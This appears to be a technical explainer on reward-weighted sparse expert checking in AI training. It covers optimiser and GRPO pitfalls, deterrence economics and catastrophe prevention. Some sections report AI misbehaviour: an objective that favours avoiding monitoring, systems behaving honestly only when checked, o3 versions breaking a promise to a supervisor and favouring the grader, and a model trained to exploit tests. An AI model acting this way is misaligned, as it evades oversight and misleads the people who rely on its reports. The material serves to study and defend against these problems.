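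An agent can't always see its reward on request. *Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Parisi, Mohammedalamen and colleagues, 2024) introduced a framework for such cases, which adds a monitor to the usual model of an agent and its environment. The monitor either shows the true reward or hides it, and the agent's actions can affect which happens. For example, the agent may have to walk to a room with sensors or wait for a supervisor to return. Hidden rewards still count towards the agent's performance.

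*Beyond Optimism* (2024) gives an example with a button that turns monitoring on. While monitoring is on, the agent observes its rewards but is penalized. The best policy is to leave monitoring off and go straight to the goal, collecting a reward the agent doesn't observe. This is sensible if the agent has already learned the task correctly, but it also means the objective favors avoiding monitoring.

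Some rewards may stay hidden whatever the agent does. *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues, 2025) has the agent assume the worst about such rewards. Suppose one path leads to gold, another to a snake, and a third to either a snake or a more valuable treasure, but the agent can never see what the third path yields. After trying the third path enough times to conclude that it can't observe the result, the agent assumes the path leads to a snake and takes the gold.

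Assuming the worst from the start would stop the agent from investigating rewards that are merely hard to see, so the algorithm sometimes switches to a second mode used only to observe rewards the agent hasn't seen yet. Kazemipour and colleagues proved the first limit on how much experience an agent needs in this setting. Their algorithm also learned faster than an earlier one on more than four dozen small benchmarks.

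This pessimism is useful for oversight because it steers a policy away from actions that nobody can ever check, but it also makes the policy give up good actions of that kind. Mohammedalamen and Bowling (2026), in *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)*, extend the framework to larger problems, where the agent uses what it learned in monitored states to predict rewards in unmonitored ones. Like Finn and colleagues' method for robots, this assumes that rewards follow the same pattern in both places.

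## What happens to the weights inside real training code?

The proof that weighted labels are right on average applies to the gradient as the formula defines it. Training code usually normalises, clips and rescales that gradient before updating the model, and each step can remove some or all of the weight. This does little harm if every episode has the same checking probability and the label is the only signal. Otherwise, it can undo the correction the weights were meant to make.

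### A constant weight and the optimiser

With plain gradient descent, a constant weight has the same effect as multiplying the learning rate $\alpha$ by that weight, which is 100 if experts check 1% of episodes.

Adam, a widely used optimiser, removes even this effect. For each parameter it keeps a running average $m$ of recent gradients and a running average $v$ of their squares, and takes the step

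$$\alpha\,\frac{m}{\sqrt v+\epsilon}$$

Multiplying every gradient by 100 multiplies both $m$ and $\sqrt v$ by 100, so the step stays the same apart from the effect of the small constant $\epsilon$. Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer*, the documentation for part of an open-source training library, gives a default $\epsilon$ of $10^{-8}$ for the AdamW variant. The weight therefore matters only for parameters with tiny gradients. If $\sqrt v$ is $10^{-8}$ before weighting, $\epsilon$ halves the unweighted step but shrinks the weighted one by only about 1%.

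Adam divides the average gradient by $\sqrt v$, which cancels the weight but not the noise from sparse labels. When noise makes up most of the gradient, checking 1% of episodes instead of all of them makes $\sqrt v$ about ten times as large relative to the average gradient. The average movement per step then falls to about a tenth, with or without the weight.

### When the weight changes what the model learns

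Adam divides each parameter's gradient by a single number, whichever episodes the gradient came from. If a developer checks flagged episodes at 50% and the rest at 5%, their weights are 2 and 20. Adam keeps that 1:10 ratio in any parameter that both kinds of episode affect, but cancels the weight in a parameter that only one kind affects. Most of a language model's parameters respond to many kinds of text, so Adam should mostly preserve the ratio between unequal weights.

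Even a constant weight matters when the training objective combines the label with another term, such as a penalty for drifting from a reference model. With a penalty of strength $\beta$, each extra point of reward multiplies an answer's odds by $e^{1/\beta}$, or about 22,000 at $\beta=0.1$. If the code omits the weight at a 1% checking rate, the average reward is a hundredth of its proper size and the factor drops to $e^{0.1}$, or about 1.1, so the policy would hardly change. Adam cannot correct this, because it rescales the reward and the penalty together. Hugging Face sets this penalty to zero by default, so the mistake would appear only when a developer turns the penalty on.

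The same applies when training uses a predictor $f$. Without the weight, the residual-corrected signal $f+I(R-f)$ averages $(1-p)f+pR$. At $p=1\%$, 99% of the average signal comes from the predictor's output, so the experts have almost no influence on the policy.

### A group of eight with one check

GRPO, the method that compares several answers to the same prompt, rescales rewards before they reach the optimiser. It replaces each reward $R_i$ in a group with an advantage:

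$$A_i=\frac{R_i-\text{group mean}}{\text{group standard deviation}}$$

Real training code adds a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. Suppose the policy makes eight attempts at a problem, an expert checks one at random and passes it, and the code records the other seven as zero. The correct weight for the checked attempt is 8.

| Reward entered for the checked pass | Group mean | Standard deviation | Advantage of the checked attempt | Advantage of each other attempt |
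|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no weight) | 0.125 | 0.33 | 2.65 | −0.38 |
| 8 (weighted) | 1 | 2.65 | 2.65 | −0.38 |

The weight multiplies the numerator and denominator equally, so it cancels out. These figures use *ABC-Align*'s definition of the standard deviation, which divides by eight. Hugging Face's *grpo_trainer.py* divides by seven instead, which gives 2.47 and −0.35. 2.47 is also the maximum for a group of eight under the bound of $(n-1)/\sqrt n$ in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (Wang, 2026), so no weight could make the checked attempt count for more.

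Some of the guarantee survives. If the expert fails the checked attempt, all eight rewards are zero and the group has no effect. Averaging over which attempt the expert checks gives

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt7}\cdot\frac18\sum_{i=1}^{8}(R_i-\bar R)\,S_i$$

where $\bar R$ is the mean label the group would have had under full labelling. Apart from the constant $1/\sqrt7$, this is the ordinary policy gradient with the group's average as a baseline. The seven unchecked attempts each get an undeserved push down, but an attempt's occasional large push up makes up for it on average. With labels of 1 and 0, and exactly one random check in every group, GRPO therefore still pushes in the right direction.

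With graded labels, training can favour worse answers, because any positive label on the single checked attempt gives the same advantage of 2.65. Suppose one style of answer always earns 0.3, while another earns 1 half the time and 0 otherwise. The second style is better on average, at 0.5, but it gets the 2.65 advantage at only half of its checks, while the first gets it at every check. Training therefore favours the first style.

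Normalisation also causes errors when checking rates differ. Suppose experts check one attempt in every group for prompt A, but one attempt in every tenth group for prompt B. The correct weights are 8 and 80, but after normalisation a checked pass has an advantage of 2.65 for either prompt, so B has a tenth of the influence it should have. Within a group, an attempt that is ten times as likely to be checked gets this large advantage ten times as often for the same quality, which recreates the bias toward suspicious-looking answers that the weights were supposed to remove.

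### How missing labels become zeros

A developer can produce these zeros without meaning to. In Hugging Face's code, a reward function can return "None" for an attempt it does not grade. By default, the code adds up each attempt's rewards, counting missing ones as zero, and normalises the totals within the group. If no reward function grades an attempt, the code issues a warning but still counts the attempt as zero in the group average.

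Adding a cheap judge removes the warning but creates a worse problem. Suppose the judge gives all eight attempts 0.7 and an expert gives the checked one 0.5. The checked attempt then totals 1.2 and the others 0.7, so it gets the maximum advantage even though the expert scored it lower than the judge did. Replacing the expert's label with the weighted residual, 8 × (0.5 − 0.7) = −1.6, fixes the sign, because the checked attempt's total drops to −0.9, below the others. But its advantage would be −2.65 for any negative residual, whether the judge was off by 0.2 or 0.01.

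The same code has an option called "normalize_then_sum", which leaves missing labels out of the average and normalises each source of reward separately. If a group has only one expert label, though, that label equals its own average and contributes nothing, so comparisons within a group need at least two labels.

### Evidence from language models

Wang shows how completely normalisation can cancel a reward's coefficient. Wang trained language-model agents on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks described in text. An agent earned 10 points for completing a task, plus a small bonus based on how well it predicted its next observation. In groups where every attempt failed, the bonus could supply most of the variation, and dividing by the standard deviation enlarged that variation to full size. Wang tried bonus coefficients of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1. The largest advantages were between 7.2 and 9.1 in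 all three runs, with no trend, and each run ended with a success rate of 1% or less. The advantages could exceed 2.65 because the code pooled up to about 200 steps in each group. Removing only the division by the standard deviation restored performance to the level of training without the bonus.

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, studied the effect of adding several rewards together before normalising. With two attempts and two pass/fail rewards, totals of 0 and 1 give the same advantages as totals of 0 and 2, so satisfying both requirements counts for no more than satisfying one. GDPO instead normalises each reward within the group, adds the results, and then normalises across the batch. It beat GRPO on tool use, mathematics and coding, raising accuracy on AIME competition problems by up to 6.3%. Only removing the standard deviation helped less. In the tool-use task, models trained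 this way matched the gains in correctness but failed to learn the required format.

For sparse checks, removing the standard deviation is more useful than this result suggests. In the group of eight, the weighted advantages become 7 and −1, and on average they have the same effect as full labelling, even when the labels are graded. Separate normalisation would still cancel a weight applied to every label in a group, so the code has to apply the weight afterwards. *Learning from Own Solutions* (Shan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) does this with a different kind of weight. After normalisation, its method multiplies each token's part of the GRPO update by a number between 0 and 1, which measures how much the token depends on seeing a correct solution. This improved results by 8.1% over GRPO across five benchmarks. None of the three studies tested inverse-probability weights.

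### What clipping removes

Most training code limits the size of an update. Hugging Face's default scales any gradient longer than 1.0 down to that length. A gradient of length 20, perhaps caused by a single heavily weighted check, therefore loses 95% of its length.

Clipping shrinks the largest batch gradients, so it favours small, frequent pushes over large, rare ones. With a residual-corrected signal, this means it favours the predictor over the checks. In the earlier example, a failing answer with a flattering phrase scores 1 when unchecked and −99 when checked, at a 1% checking rate. Suppose each batch contains one such answer, which dominates the gradient, and an unchecked answer produces a gradient of length 1. Over 100 batches, 99 push toward the phrase with length 1, and one pushes away with length 99, which clipping reduces to 1. The average push is +0.98 instead of 0, so the policy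 learns the phrase almost as fast as it would without checks.

Larger batches reduce this problem because the code clips the gradient after averaging over the batch. A constant weight can make it worse by making every gradient larger. If nearly every batch's gradient exceeds the limit, a batch with ten checks has the same influence as a batch with one.

Adam has a milder version of the same bias. With its usual settings, a single large gradient in a parameter that has had almost none moves that parameter by about 32 times the learning rate in total, whether the weight was 20 or 2,000. Adam divides each step by the square root of $v$, a running average of squared gradients over roughly the last 1,000 steps. When heavily weighted checks arrive every hundred steps, $v$ stays nearly constant, and gradients in opposite directions still nearly cancel. When those checks are many thousands of steps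 apart, each one raises $v$ and so shrinks its own step, but $v$ has fallen again by the time later small gradients arrive. The frequent small gradients therefore outweigh the rare large ones.

GRPO and related methods can also clip changes in the policy. If the code reuses a batch for several updates, it stops rewarding an increase in a token's probability once the probability has risen by 20%, and a decrease once it has fallen by 20%. With a larger weight, the probability reaches the same limit sooner. If 99 unchecked batches each raise a token's probability by 1%, the probability grows to 2.68 times its starting value. If one heavily weighted check then cuts it by about 20%, it is still 2.14 times its starting value. Hugging Face's default uses each batch for only one update, so the limit has no effect unless a developer changes that setting.

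Other features can remove the weight. NVIDIA's *nemo_rl.algorithms.grpo* describes an optional scaling step that first forces every reward into a set range, from 0 to 1 by default. A corrected reward of −99 would become 0, and a weighted pass of 100 would become 1. Hugging Face's code also has an "importance sampling" ratio, which corrects for small differences between the software that generates answers and the software that trains on them. If $1/p$ were included in this ratio, the default settings would throw out the checks that matter most, because the code discards any answer whose ratio exceeds 3.

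### Networks that fit all their training data

An older worry is that weights lose their effect when a network trains repeatedly on a fixed dataset. In *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, Byrd and Lipton (2018) trained networks to tell cats from dogs, with weights on the two classes ranging from 256:1 to 1:256. The weights changed the predictions early in training, but the effect had mostly vanished after 1,000 passes through the data. For each of 17 weightings, they took a majority vote over nine runs, and on an average test image 82% of the 17 votes agreed. Among runs that differed only in their random starting point, 78% agreed.

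A small language model, BERT, behaved similarly when Byrd and Lipton trained it to recognise paraphrases. However, the most extreme weights lost their influence only after more than 100 passes through the training data, and developers usually stop after three or four.

The weights fade because a large network doesn't have to choose which examples to get right. With the usual loss, an example that the network classifies correctly by a wide margin $m$ contributes about $e^{-m}$. A weight $w$ changes this to

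$$w\,e^{-m}=e^{-(m-\ln w)}$$

so a weight of 256 has the same effect as reducing the margin by 5.5. That is a lot when margins are near 5 and very little when they reach 500, and on data that the network can fit perfectly, training keeps increasing them.

Later work supports this explanation and identifies exceptions. Xu, Ye and Ruan's *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (2021) gives a theoretical account of the fading. *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* (2021) found that weights work better with losses that shrink like a power of the margin, such as $1/m$. With these losses, a weight multiplies the margin an example needs instead of adding a fixed amount, so its effect doesn't fade as margins grow. Penalising large parameters also restored part of the effect in Byrd and Lipton's experiments, but the result depended on the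 penalty's strength. *Thumb on the Scale* (2025) studies how best to set weights when retraining only a network's last layer, which has too few parameters to fit every training example.

Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026) studied the early phase of training in *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*. They trained a small network on handwritten digits, with 100 examples of each of two digits and 10 of each of two others. Without weights, the network learned to tell the common digits apart by step 40 and the rare ones only at step 183. With weights, it made balanced progress on all four by step 70. In their simplified mathematical model, training with or without weights eventually gives the same result.

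On-policy reinforcement learning mostly avoids the problem because it trains on fresh episodes rather than repeating a fixed set until the loss vanishes. The risk is greater for a reward model, or for DPO, trained for many epochs on a small set of unevenly checked labels. Byrd and Lipton found that removing examples of one class changed what the network learned, and that weighting the loss failed to undo the change. A reward model trained mainly on flagged episodes could likewise stay biased toward them despite correct weights. Early stopping helps. Correcting the reward model's grades with fresh random checks also helps, because that correction doesn't depend on the loss weights having changed what the reward model learned.

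*Filter-then-Weight* (2026) selects examples for fine-tuning language models and then computes a weight for each. Weights computed from raw gradients made performance worse than selection alone, but weights that accounted for how the optimiser would rescale the gradients helped. Although these weights were learned and had no guarantee of unbiasedness, the result shows that weights that look right for the raw gradient can be wrong for the update the model receives.

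### Keeping the guarantee in code

The simplest way to combine GRPO with sparse checks is to check whole groups. The developer picks each group with probability $p$ and has experts label all eight attempts. The code normalises the experts' labels to get advantages $A^R$, separately normalises the judge's grades to get $A^f$, as *ABC-Align* does, and only then applies the weight:

$$A^f+\frac{I}{p}\,(A^R-A^f)$$

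On average, this equals $A^R$, the advantage under full labelling, for any label scale and any mixture of checking rates. The drawback is that experts use eight labels on one prompt, which may be less informative than one label on each of eight prompts.

If experts label only $n$ of the eight attempts, chosen at random, the code should average only those $n$ labels and skip the division by the standard deviation. This method needs at least two labels per group. Each label is part of the average subtracted from it, so the full multiplier for each labelled attempt is $8/n$ times $n/(n-1)$. If a group has only one label, or if checking rates differ within the group, a baseline from earlier batches is safer than a group average.

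The remaining steps need some care too:

- Keep the penalty for drifting from the reference model outside the weighted term.
- Turn off any step that forces rewards into a fixed range.
- Raise the gradient limit until it rarely applies, and lower the learning rate if training becomes unstable. Log how often the limit affects batches with heavily weighted checks.
- If $p$ is constant and the labels are the only signal, leave the weight out. It adds nothing except a greater risk of clipping.

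A developer can test all of this before starting a long run by taking one batch with every label known, simulating the random selection of labels several thousand times, and averaging the gradients after normalisation and clipping. The average should match the gradient from full labelling, although it can differ by a constant factor if the labels are the only training signal. Any other mismatch means some step in the code is removing the weights.

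## Can rare but heavily weighted checks train misbehaviour away?

If the training code preserves the weights, one violation caught at a 1% checking rate counts as much in training as a hundred unweighted ones. That can make misbehaviour earn less reward on average than good behaviour. But the policy will usually misbehave many times before anyone catches it. The weights also help only if the system behaves the same way whether or not it is being checked, and if the reviewers judge it correctly.

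### Becker's argument for rare, heavy fines

Economists have studied the same trade-off between frequency and severity in law enforcement. Becker (1968), in *Crime and Punishment*, asked how much a society should spend on catching offenders and how severely it should punish them. Catching offenders requires paying for police and courts, while a fine costs society almost nothing because it only moves money from one person to another.

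Suppose a city fines every illegally parked car $20. It could instead inspect 1% of cars and fine violators $2,000. The average fine per violation is $20 either way, so both policies deter a risk-neutral driver equally, meaning one who cares only about the average cost. In general, a fine of $G/p$ imposed with probability $p$ costs the offender

$$p\times\frac Gp=G$$

on average. Becker concluded that if all offenders were risk-neutral, society would do best to lower $p$ almost to zero and raise the fine to match. Polinsky and Shavell (2008), in *Law, Public Enforcement of*, trace the rule of dividing the harm by the probability of detection back to Jeremy Bentham in 1789.

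Inverse-probability weighting can also deter misbehaviour that earns a reward elsewhere, because it keeps the average penalty as large as if experts checked every episode. Suppose a coding system can cheat to raise its automatic test score by 0.5, and an expert who sees the cheating subtracts 1. If experts check 1% of episodes, the penalty without weighting averages only 0.01, so cheating gains 0.49 on average. With a weight of 100, the penalty averages 1, so cheating loses 0.5 on average.

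The noise is the same too. Becker gives the variance of a fine $f$ as $p(1-p)f^2$. Substituting $f=G/p$ turns this into

$$G^2\Big(\frac1p-1\Big)$$

which is the noise that sparse checking adds to a label of size $G$. For the $2,000 parking fine, the standard deviation is about $199 around an average of $20.

A risk-neutral driver ignores variation in the fines, but variation in the penalties means a training run needs extra steps or larger batches. Becker's approach of checking rarely and penalising heavily therefore benefits the developer much less than it benefits the city.

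### Limits that law and training share

Real offenders may not be risk-neutral. Becker cites studies of seven serious crimes in which the number of offences usually responded more to the probability of conviction than to the severity of punishment. In Becker's model, this means offenders prefer risk, so a small chance of a heavy penalty deters them less than a sure penalty of the same expected size.

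The plain policy gradient is risk-neutral because its average depends only on the average reward. Gradient clipping changes this by reducing the effect of rare, large penalties more than that of small, frequent rewards.

Fines have a similar ceiling, because people can't pay more than they own. If a driver has only $500, the $2,000 fine averages $5 per violation instead of $20.

A ceiling also removes what economists call marginal deterrence, the incentive to commit a smaller offence instead of a larger one. Polinsky and Shavell use the example of a kidnapper deciding whether to kill the victim. If kidnapping and murder both carry the maximum sentence, the law gives the kidnapper no reason to spare the victim. In training, suppose a minor lie earns a label of 0.5 and a serious one earns 0. With a baseline of 1 and a checking rate of 1%, their weighted penalties are −50 and −100. If the code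 clips both penalties to the same size, training discourages the two lies equally.

Becker also mentions that juries may refuse to convict when punishments are very harsh. Expert reviewers might likewise soften their verdicts if they know that the code will multiply them by 100. The developer should therefore hide the weights from reviewers, especially if the checking rate varies between episodes.

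### Where training differs from deterrence

Fines apply only to offenders, whereas inverse-probability weights multiply good labels as well as bad ones. Suppose good episodes earn a label of 1, misbehaviour earns 0, and 0.1% of episodes contain misbehaviour. At a 1% checking rate, the two kinds of checked episode get these multipliers:

| Baseline | Checked good episode | Caught misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
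| 0 | +100 | 0 |
| 0.999 | +0.1 | −99.9 |

Without a baseline, catching misbehaviour has no direct effect, and training discourages it only by making everything else more likely. With a baseline equal to the average label, the weights work much like Becker's fines, with a tiny reward for each good episode and a heavy penalty for each caught offence. Both methods give the same gradient on average, but the one without a baseline is far noisier.

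The other big difference is that a driver can be deterred by reading the sign about the $2,000 fine, without ever parking illegally. A policy gradient changes the policy only through episodes that have happened and received labels, so a penalty for an act that no one has caught yet has no effect on the policy.

This contrast is less clear for capable language models, because they can also act on what they have read about their training. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, a study by Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, and OpenAI. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from early and late in a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training, and trained two copies of each on thousands of invented articles, memos and papers. One copy's documents described a grader that rewarded finishing the task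 at any cost and company leaders who wanted honesty. The other copy's documents reversed the two preferences.

In the test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, but then needed the tool to finish its coding task.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
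| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version therefore changed its behaviour a great deal without ever being penalised for breaking this promise. A stated policy of rare checks and heavy penalties might deter such a model before anyone catches it. The experiment didn't test that, because the documents changed the model's beliefs about the grader's preferences, not about how often it checked or how heavily it punished. A developer also can't rely on the model believing the policy, or on it responding to the average penalty as Becker's risk-neutral offender does.

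### The wait for the first caught case

If 0.1% of episodes contain misbehaviour and experts check a random 1%, the chance that an episode both contains misbehaviour and gets a check is

$$0.001\times0.01=0.00001$$

On average, the developer catches the first case after 100,000 episodes, by which time the system has misbehaved about 100 times. But there is a 37% chance that the developer catches none of the first 100 acts, and it takes about 300 acts, or 300,000 episodes, to have a 95% chance of catching at least one.

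A larger weight makes the policy change more once a check finds misbehaviour, but it does not shorten the wait for that to happen, because until then there is no case to apply the weight to.

If experts check each episode with probability $p$, the expected number of acts of misbehaviour up to and including the first catch is $1/p$, however rare the misbehaviour is. Suppose $p$ is 1%. If misbehaviour occurs in 0.01% of episodes instead of 0.1%, the expected wait for the first catch grows from 100,000 episodes to a million, but it still includes about 100 acts. That number falls only if experts check misbehaving episodes more often. If a filter flags those episodes and experts check half of the flagged ones, the expected number falls to two.

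Catching misbehaviour once also rarely ends it. Suppose each catch cuts the rate of misbehaviour to a third of its previous level. The table shows the expected waits between catches if experts keep checking 1% of episodes.

| Catch | Rate of misbehaviour before it | Further episodes needed | Further acts of misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 in 1,000 | 100,000 | 100 |
| Second | 1 in 3,000 | 300,000 | 100 |
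| Third | 1 in 9,000 | 900,000 | 100 |

After 1.3 million episodes and about 300 acts of misbehaviour, the system misbehaves in 1 in 27,000 episodes. The training signal weakens as misbehaviour becomes rarer, so each further improvement takes more episodes but the same number of acts. The figures also rely on the assumption that penalising one kind of misbehaviour discourages all the others. If the system has ten ways to misbehave, and learning to avoid one has no effect on the rest, the checks have to catch each of them repeatedly.

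### Small errors and catastrophic ones

Whether 100 acts of misbehaviour are tolerable depends on how much harm each one does. If every act wastes $5 of a customer's money, the developer can refund the $500. If one act could destroy a company's records or kill someone, changing the policy after catching one act doesn't make up for the harm the 99 uncaught acts may have done.

Christiano has studied these cases as separate problems. He calls a situation low-stakes if no small set of decisions matters much, so only average behaviour over a long period counts. In such a situation, the system may handle a new kind of case badly for a while, but the developer keeps collecting labels and retraining, and the system adapts before the damage adds up.

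In the formal version, $\rho$ is the most that a single decision can cost, $k$ is the delay, measured in decisions, before the system can train on new data, and $T$ is the total number of decisions. The goal is to keep the total loss, compared with a system that does what people want, within a constant multiple of

$$\rho k\sqrt T$$

With a hundred times as many decisions, this limit is only ten times as large, so the limit on the average loss per decision falls to a tenth. Christiano argues that a developer could reach this goal with ordinary gradient descent if the training signal were an unbiased estimate of how good each decision is. Weighted random checks give an unbiased estimate of the experts' judgement, so they suit low-stakes work.

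Checking fewer episodes still raises the limit. In the standard proof for convex problems, where gradient descent can't get stuck in a poor solution, the limit grows with the square root of the average squared gradient. Checking 1% of episodes multiplies that average by 100 and the limit by 10. Neural networks aren't convex, but Christiano expects something similar to hold for them, though he has no proof.

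The limit means little when $\rho k$ is large compared with everything at stake. *Learning with catastrophes* (Christiano, 2016) covers this case, defining a catastrophe as an event so bad that it must not happen even once. One example is a self-driving car that accelerates to 65 miles per hour in a residential area and hits a pedestrian. Even checking every episode wouldn't prevent this, because the label arrives after the crash.

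Christiano's proposal moves the checks to before the system acts in the real world. It assumes a judge who can look at any record of observations and actions, including an invented one, and decide whether it shows a catastrophic choice. The ideal procedure has three steps:

1. Search through all possible situations for one in which the system would act catastrophically.
2. If the search finds one, train the system on it with a reward of −1 and search again.
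3. Let the system act for real only when the search finds nothing.

Nobody can search every possible situation, so Christiano suggested adversarial training, in which a second system is rewarded for inventing situations that provoke a catastrophe. He thought this had serious problems and would not be enough on its own.

Inverse-probability weights don't apply when an adversary searches for failures. The adversary picks cases because they are likely to go wrong, not at random from real use, so there is no known probability to divide by. The failures it finds can't be used to estimate how often the system misbehaves in practice, though random checks are not enough to rule out a catastrophe.

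### Large penalties in Atari games

In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) tested whether large penalties alone could stop an agent from doing something forbidden. They defined one catastrophe in each of three Atari games: moving the paddle too close to the bottom of the screen in Pong, shooting the player's own barriers in Space Invaders, and losing a life on the first level in Road Runner.

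At first, a person watched the agent and blocked every catastrophic action. The researchers then compared two ways of continuing. One was to train a network to imitate the person's decisions and keep blocking. The other was to stop blocking and penalise the agent for each catastrophe. In Pong and Road Runner, the penalty was larger than the most reward the agent could earn in a whole episode, so the agent could never come out ahead by causing a catastrophe.

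The penalties greatly reduced catastrophes, but the rate did not appear to be heading for zero in any of the three games. The Space Invaders result is weaker evidence because the training code clipped all rewards to +1 or −1, which prevented large penalties.

To find out why the agent kept trying forbidden moves in Pong, Saunders and colleagues counted the attempts of an agent that still had the blocker. They compared agents that were still learning with agents whose parameters were frozen. They also compared sampling actions from the policy with always taking the most likely action.

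| How the agent picked actions | Attempts per 1,000 episodes, still learning | Attempts per 1,000 episodes, learning switched off |
|---|---|---|
| At random from the policy | 12 | 3 |
| Always the most likely action | 79 | 0 |

Random exploration can't explain this pattern, because the agent that always took its most likely action attempted more catastrophic actions while it was learning. Saunders and colleagues attribute the pattern to catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses one skill while training on others. Once the agent avoided the forbidden zone, it stopped receiving penalties there, and later updates gradually erased what it had learned. Even after it had mastered the game, its probability of a catastrophic action varied between about one in a billion and 30%.

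This experiment penalised every catastrophe, so it tested heavy penalties but not rare checks. Rare checks would probably make forgetting worse. If experts caught only 1% of catastrophes, the agent would cause about 100 for each penalty that reminded it to avoid them. The networks were small by current standards, and larger ones may forget less. But the result shows that a penalty can fail to end misbehaviour even when it is large enough to make misbehaviour irrational.

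Blocking worked better. The agents caused no catastrophes in Pong or Space Invaders, and in Road Runner blocking cut the death rate from 0.005 to 0.0001 per frame. An earlier Road Runner blocker had failed after 16 million frames, when the agent learned to wait in the top right corner of the screen and die there, a danger the blocker did not detect. Dying at the right moment let the agent replay part of the first level, where points were easier to get.

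Training examples for the blocker also took longer to collect as the agent became safer. The blocker for Pong needed 120 examples of attempted catastrophes. At first the agent attempted a catastrophe once every 166 observations, so at 0.8 seconds per observation a person needed about four hours to collect them. Once the agent had learned to avoid catastrophes, it attempted one about every 100,000 observations, and collecting 120 examples would have taken 110 days.

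### When behaviour depends on being checked

So far, the checks have been a fair sample of what the system does. Suppose instead that a system is always honest when checked and honest 60% of the time otherwise. Every label is then 1, and the weighted estimate averages

$$p\times\frac1p\times1=1.0$$

The true rate of honesty at $p=1\%$ is 0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 0.6 = 0.604. Rarer checks make the gap wider:

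| Checking probability | Weighted estimate | True rate of honesty |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.0 | 0.80 |
| 10% | 1.0 | 0.64 |
| 1% | 1.0 | 0.604 |

More labels would only make the developer more confident in the wrong number. Training also stalls, because with a baseline of 1 every checked episode has a multiplier of zero and so does nothing to discourage the dishonesty.

The proof that weighting is unbiased assumes that the episode is settled before the random choice of whether to check it. Here that choice affects the episode, because the system behaves honestly when it recognises a check. Experts see about 1.7% of honest episodes and no dishonest ones, so a dishonest episode has zero probability of being checked, and no weight can correct for that. The estimate is still biased if the system recognises only some checks. If it recognises half of them and never mistakes an unchecked episode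 for a checked one, the estimated share of honest episodes is 0.8, while the true share is 0.602.

Randomly choosing which episodes to check after they end prevents a system from behaving well only when it will be checked, provided that it can't predict the choice. A developer who isn't sure whether it can might have a predictor, such as an AI judge, grade both checked and unchecked episodes. If the system behaves the same way in both, the two average grades should differ only by chance. Suppose instead that the system is always honest in checked episodes but dishonest in 40% of the others. A judge that passes every honest answer and fails 90% of dishonest ones would average 1.0 on the checked episodes and 0.64 on the others, a difference that a few hundred checks would easily reveal.

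The same judge would also lower the residual-corrected estimate to 0.644. Its grades are right on all the checked episodes, so the correction is zero and its grades on the unchecked episodes are left unchanged. A judge that can't recognise the dishonesty wouldn't lower the estimate, and the similarity between the two averages would then be falsely reassuring.

### When the trusted label is wrong

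Weighting treats the expert's label as the truth. Occasional random mistakes do limited damage, and the law-enforcement literature gives a simple measure of it. Let $\varepsilon_A$ be the chance that a court acquits a guilty person it has caught, and $\varepsilon_C$ the chance that it convicts an innocent one. Polinsky and Shavell explain that both kinds of error weaken deterrence. With a fine $f$, breaking the law adds

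$$pf\,(1-\varepsilon_A-\varepsilon_C)$$

to a person's expected fines. The same factor appears in training. If reviewers pass 20% of bad episodes and fail 1% of good ones, bad episodes average 0.20 and good ones 0.99. The difference is 0.79 instead of 1, so training still pushes the right way, only less strongly.

Individual verdicts become hard to interpret, though. If only 0.1% of episodes are bad, about 93% of the failing labels belong to good episodes, so a developer who investigates each failure would mostly find nothing wrong.

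The factor turns negative when reviewers find bad work more convincing than good work. Suppose they pass 95% of polished but false answers and only 70% of honest admissions that a task couldn't be done. The false answers then score 0.25 higher on average, so training makes them more common. Inverse-probability weights preserve this gap exactly, and extra checks only reduce the noise in the push toward false answers. If a cheap judge had been right about those answers, residual correction would replace its verdicts with the reviewers' mistakes.

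Systematic mistakes of this kind are dangerous even when every decision is low-stakes. Christiano warns that if people can't understand what an AI system is doing, things can get worse in thousands of small steps, with no single disaster to alert anyone.

The o3 experiments suggest that training can also teach a model to pursue the grader's approval itself. Besides testing honesty, the researchers tested harmless choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. They taught each copy of the model that the grader favoured one style while users, company leaders or a fictional EU law favoured the other. Across 14 coding tests and four stages of training, later versions sided with the grader more, a trend that was clear on average but mixed on some tests. Their choices changed much less in conflicts that didn't involve the grader.

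Training a model to cheat had a similar effect. Redwood Research trained a version of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b to exploit its tests, and that version followed the grader's preferred style much more than the original did. The average shift rose from 33 to 86 percentage points. For Kimi K2.5, it rose only from 2 to 15.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account of the work, explains that a model like this may pursue what looks correct to an imperfect grader instead of what is correct. Weighted checks would reward that habit as strongly as full labelling would.

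Sparse checking lets a developer spend more time on each label. A four-hour review might expose false answers that a one-hour review would pass, in which case one label from the longer review would be more useful than four misleading labels from shorter ones. But even a perfect review can't distinguish an honest model from one that answers honestly because it expects the grader to reward honesty. Both earn the same label, so giving that label 100 times the weight doesn't help.
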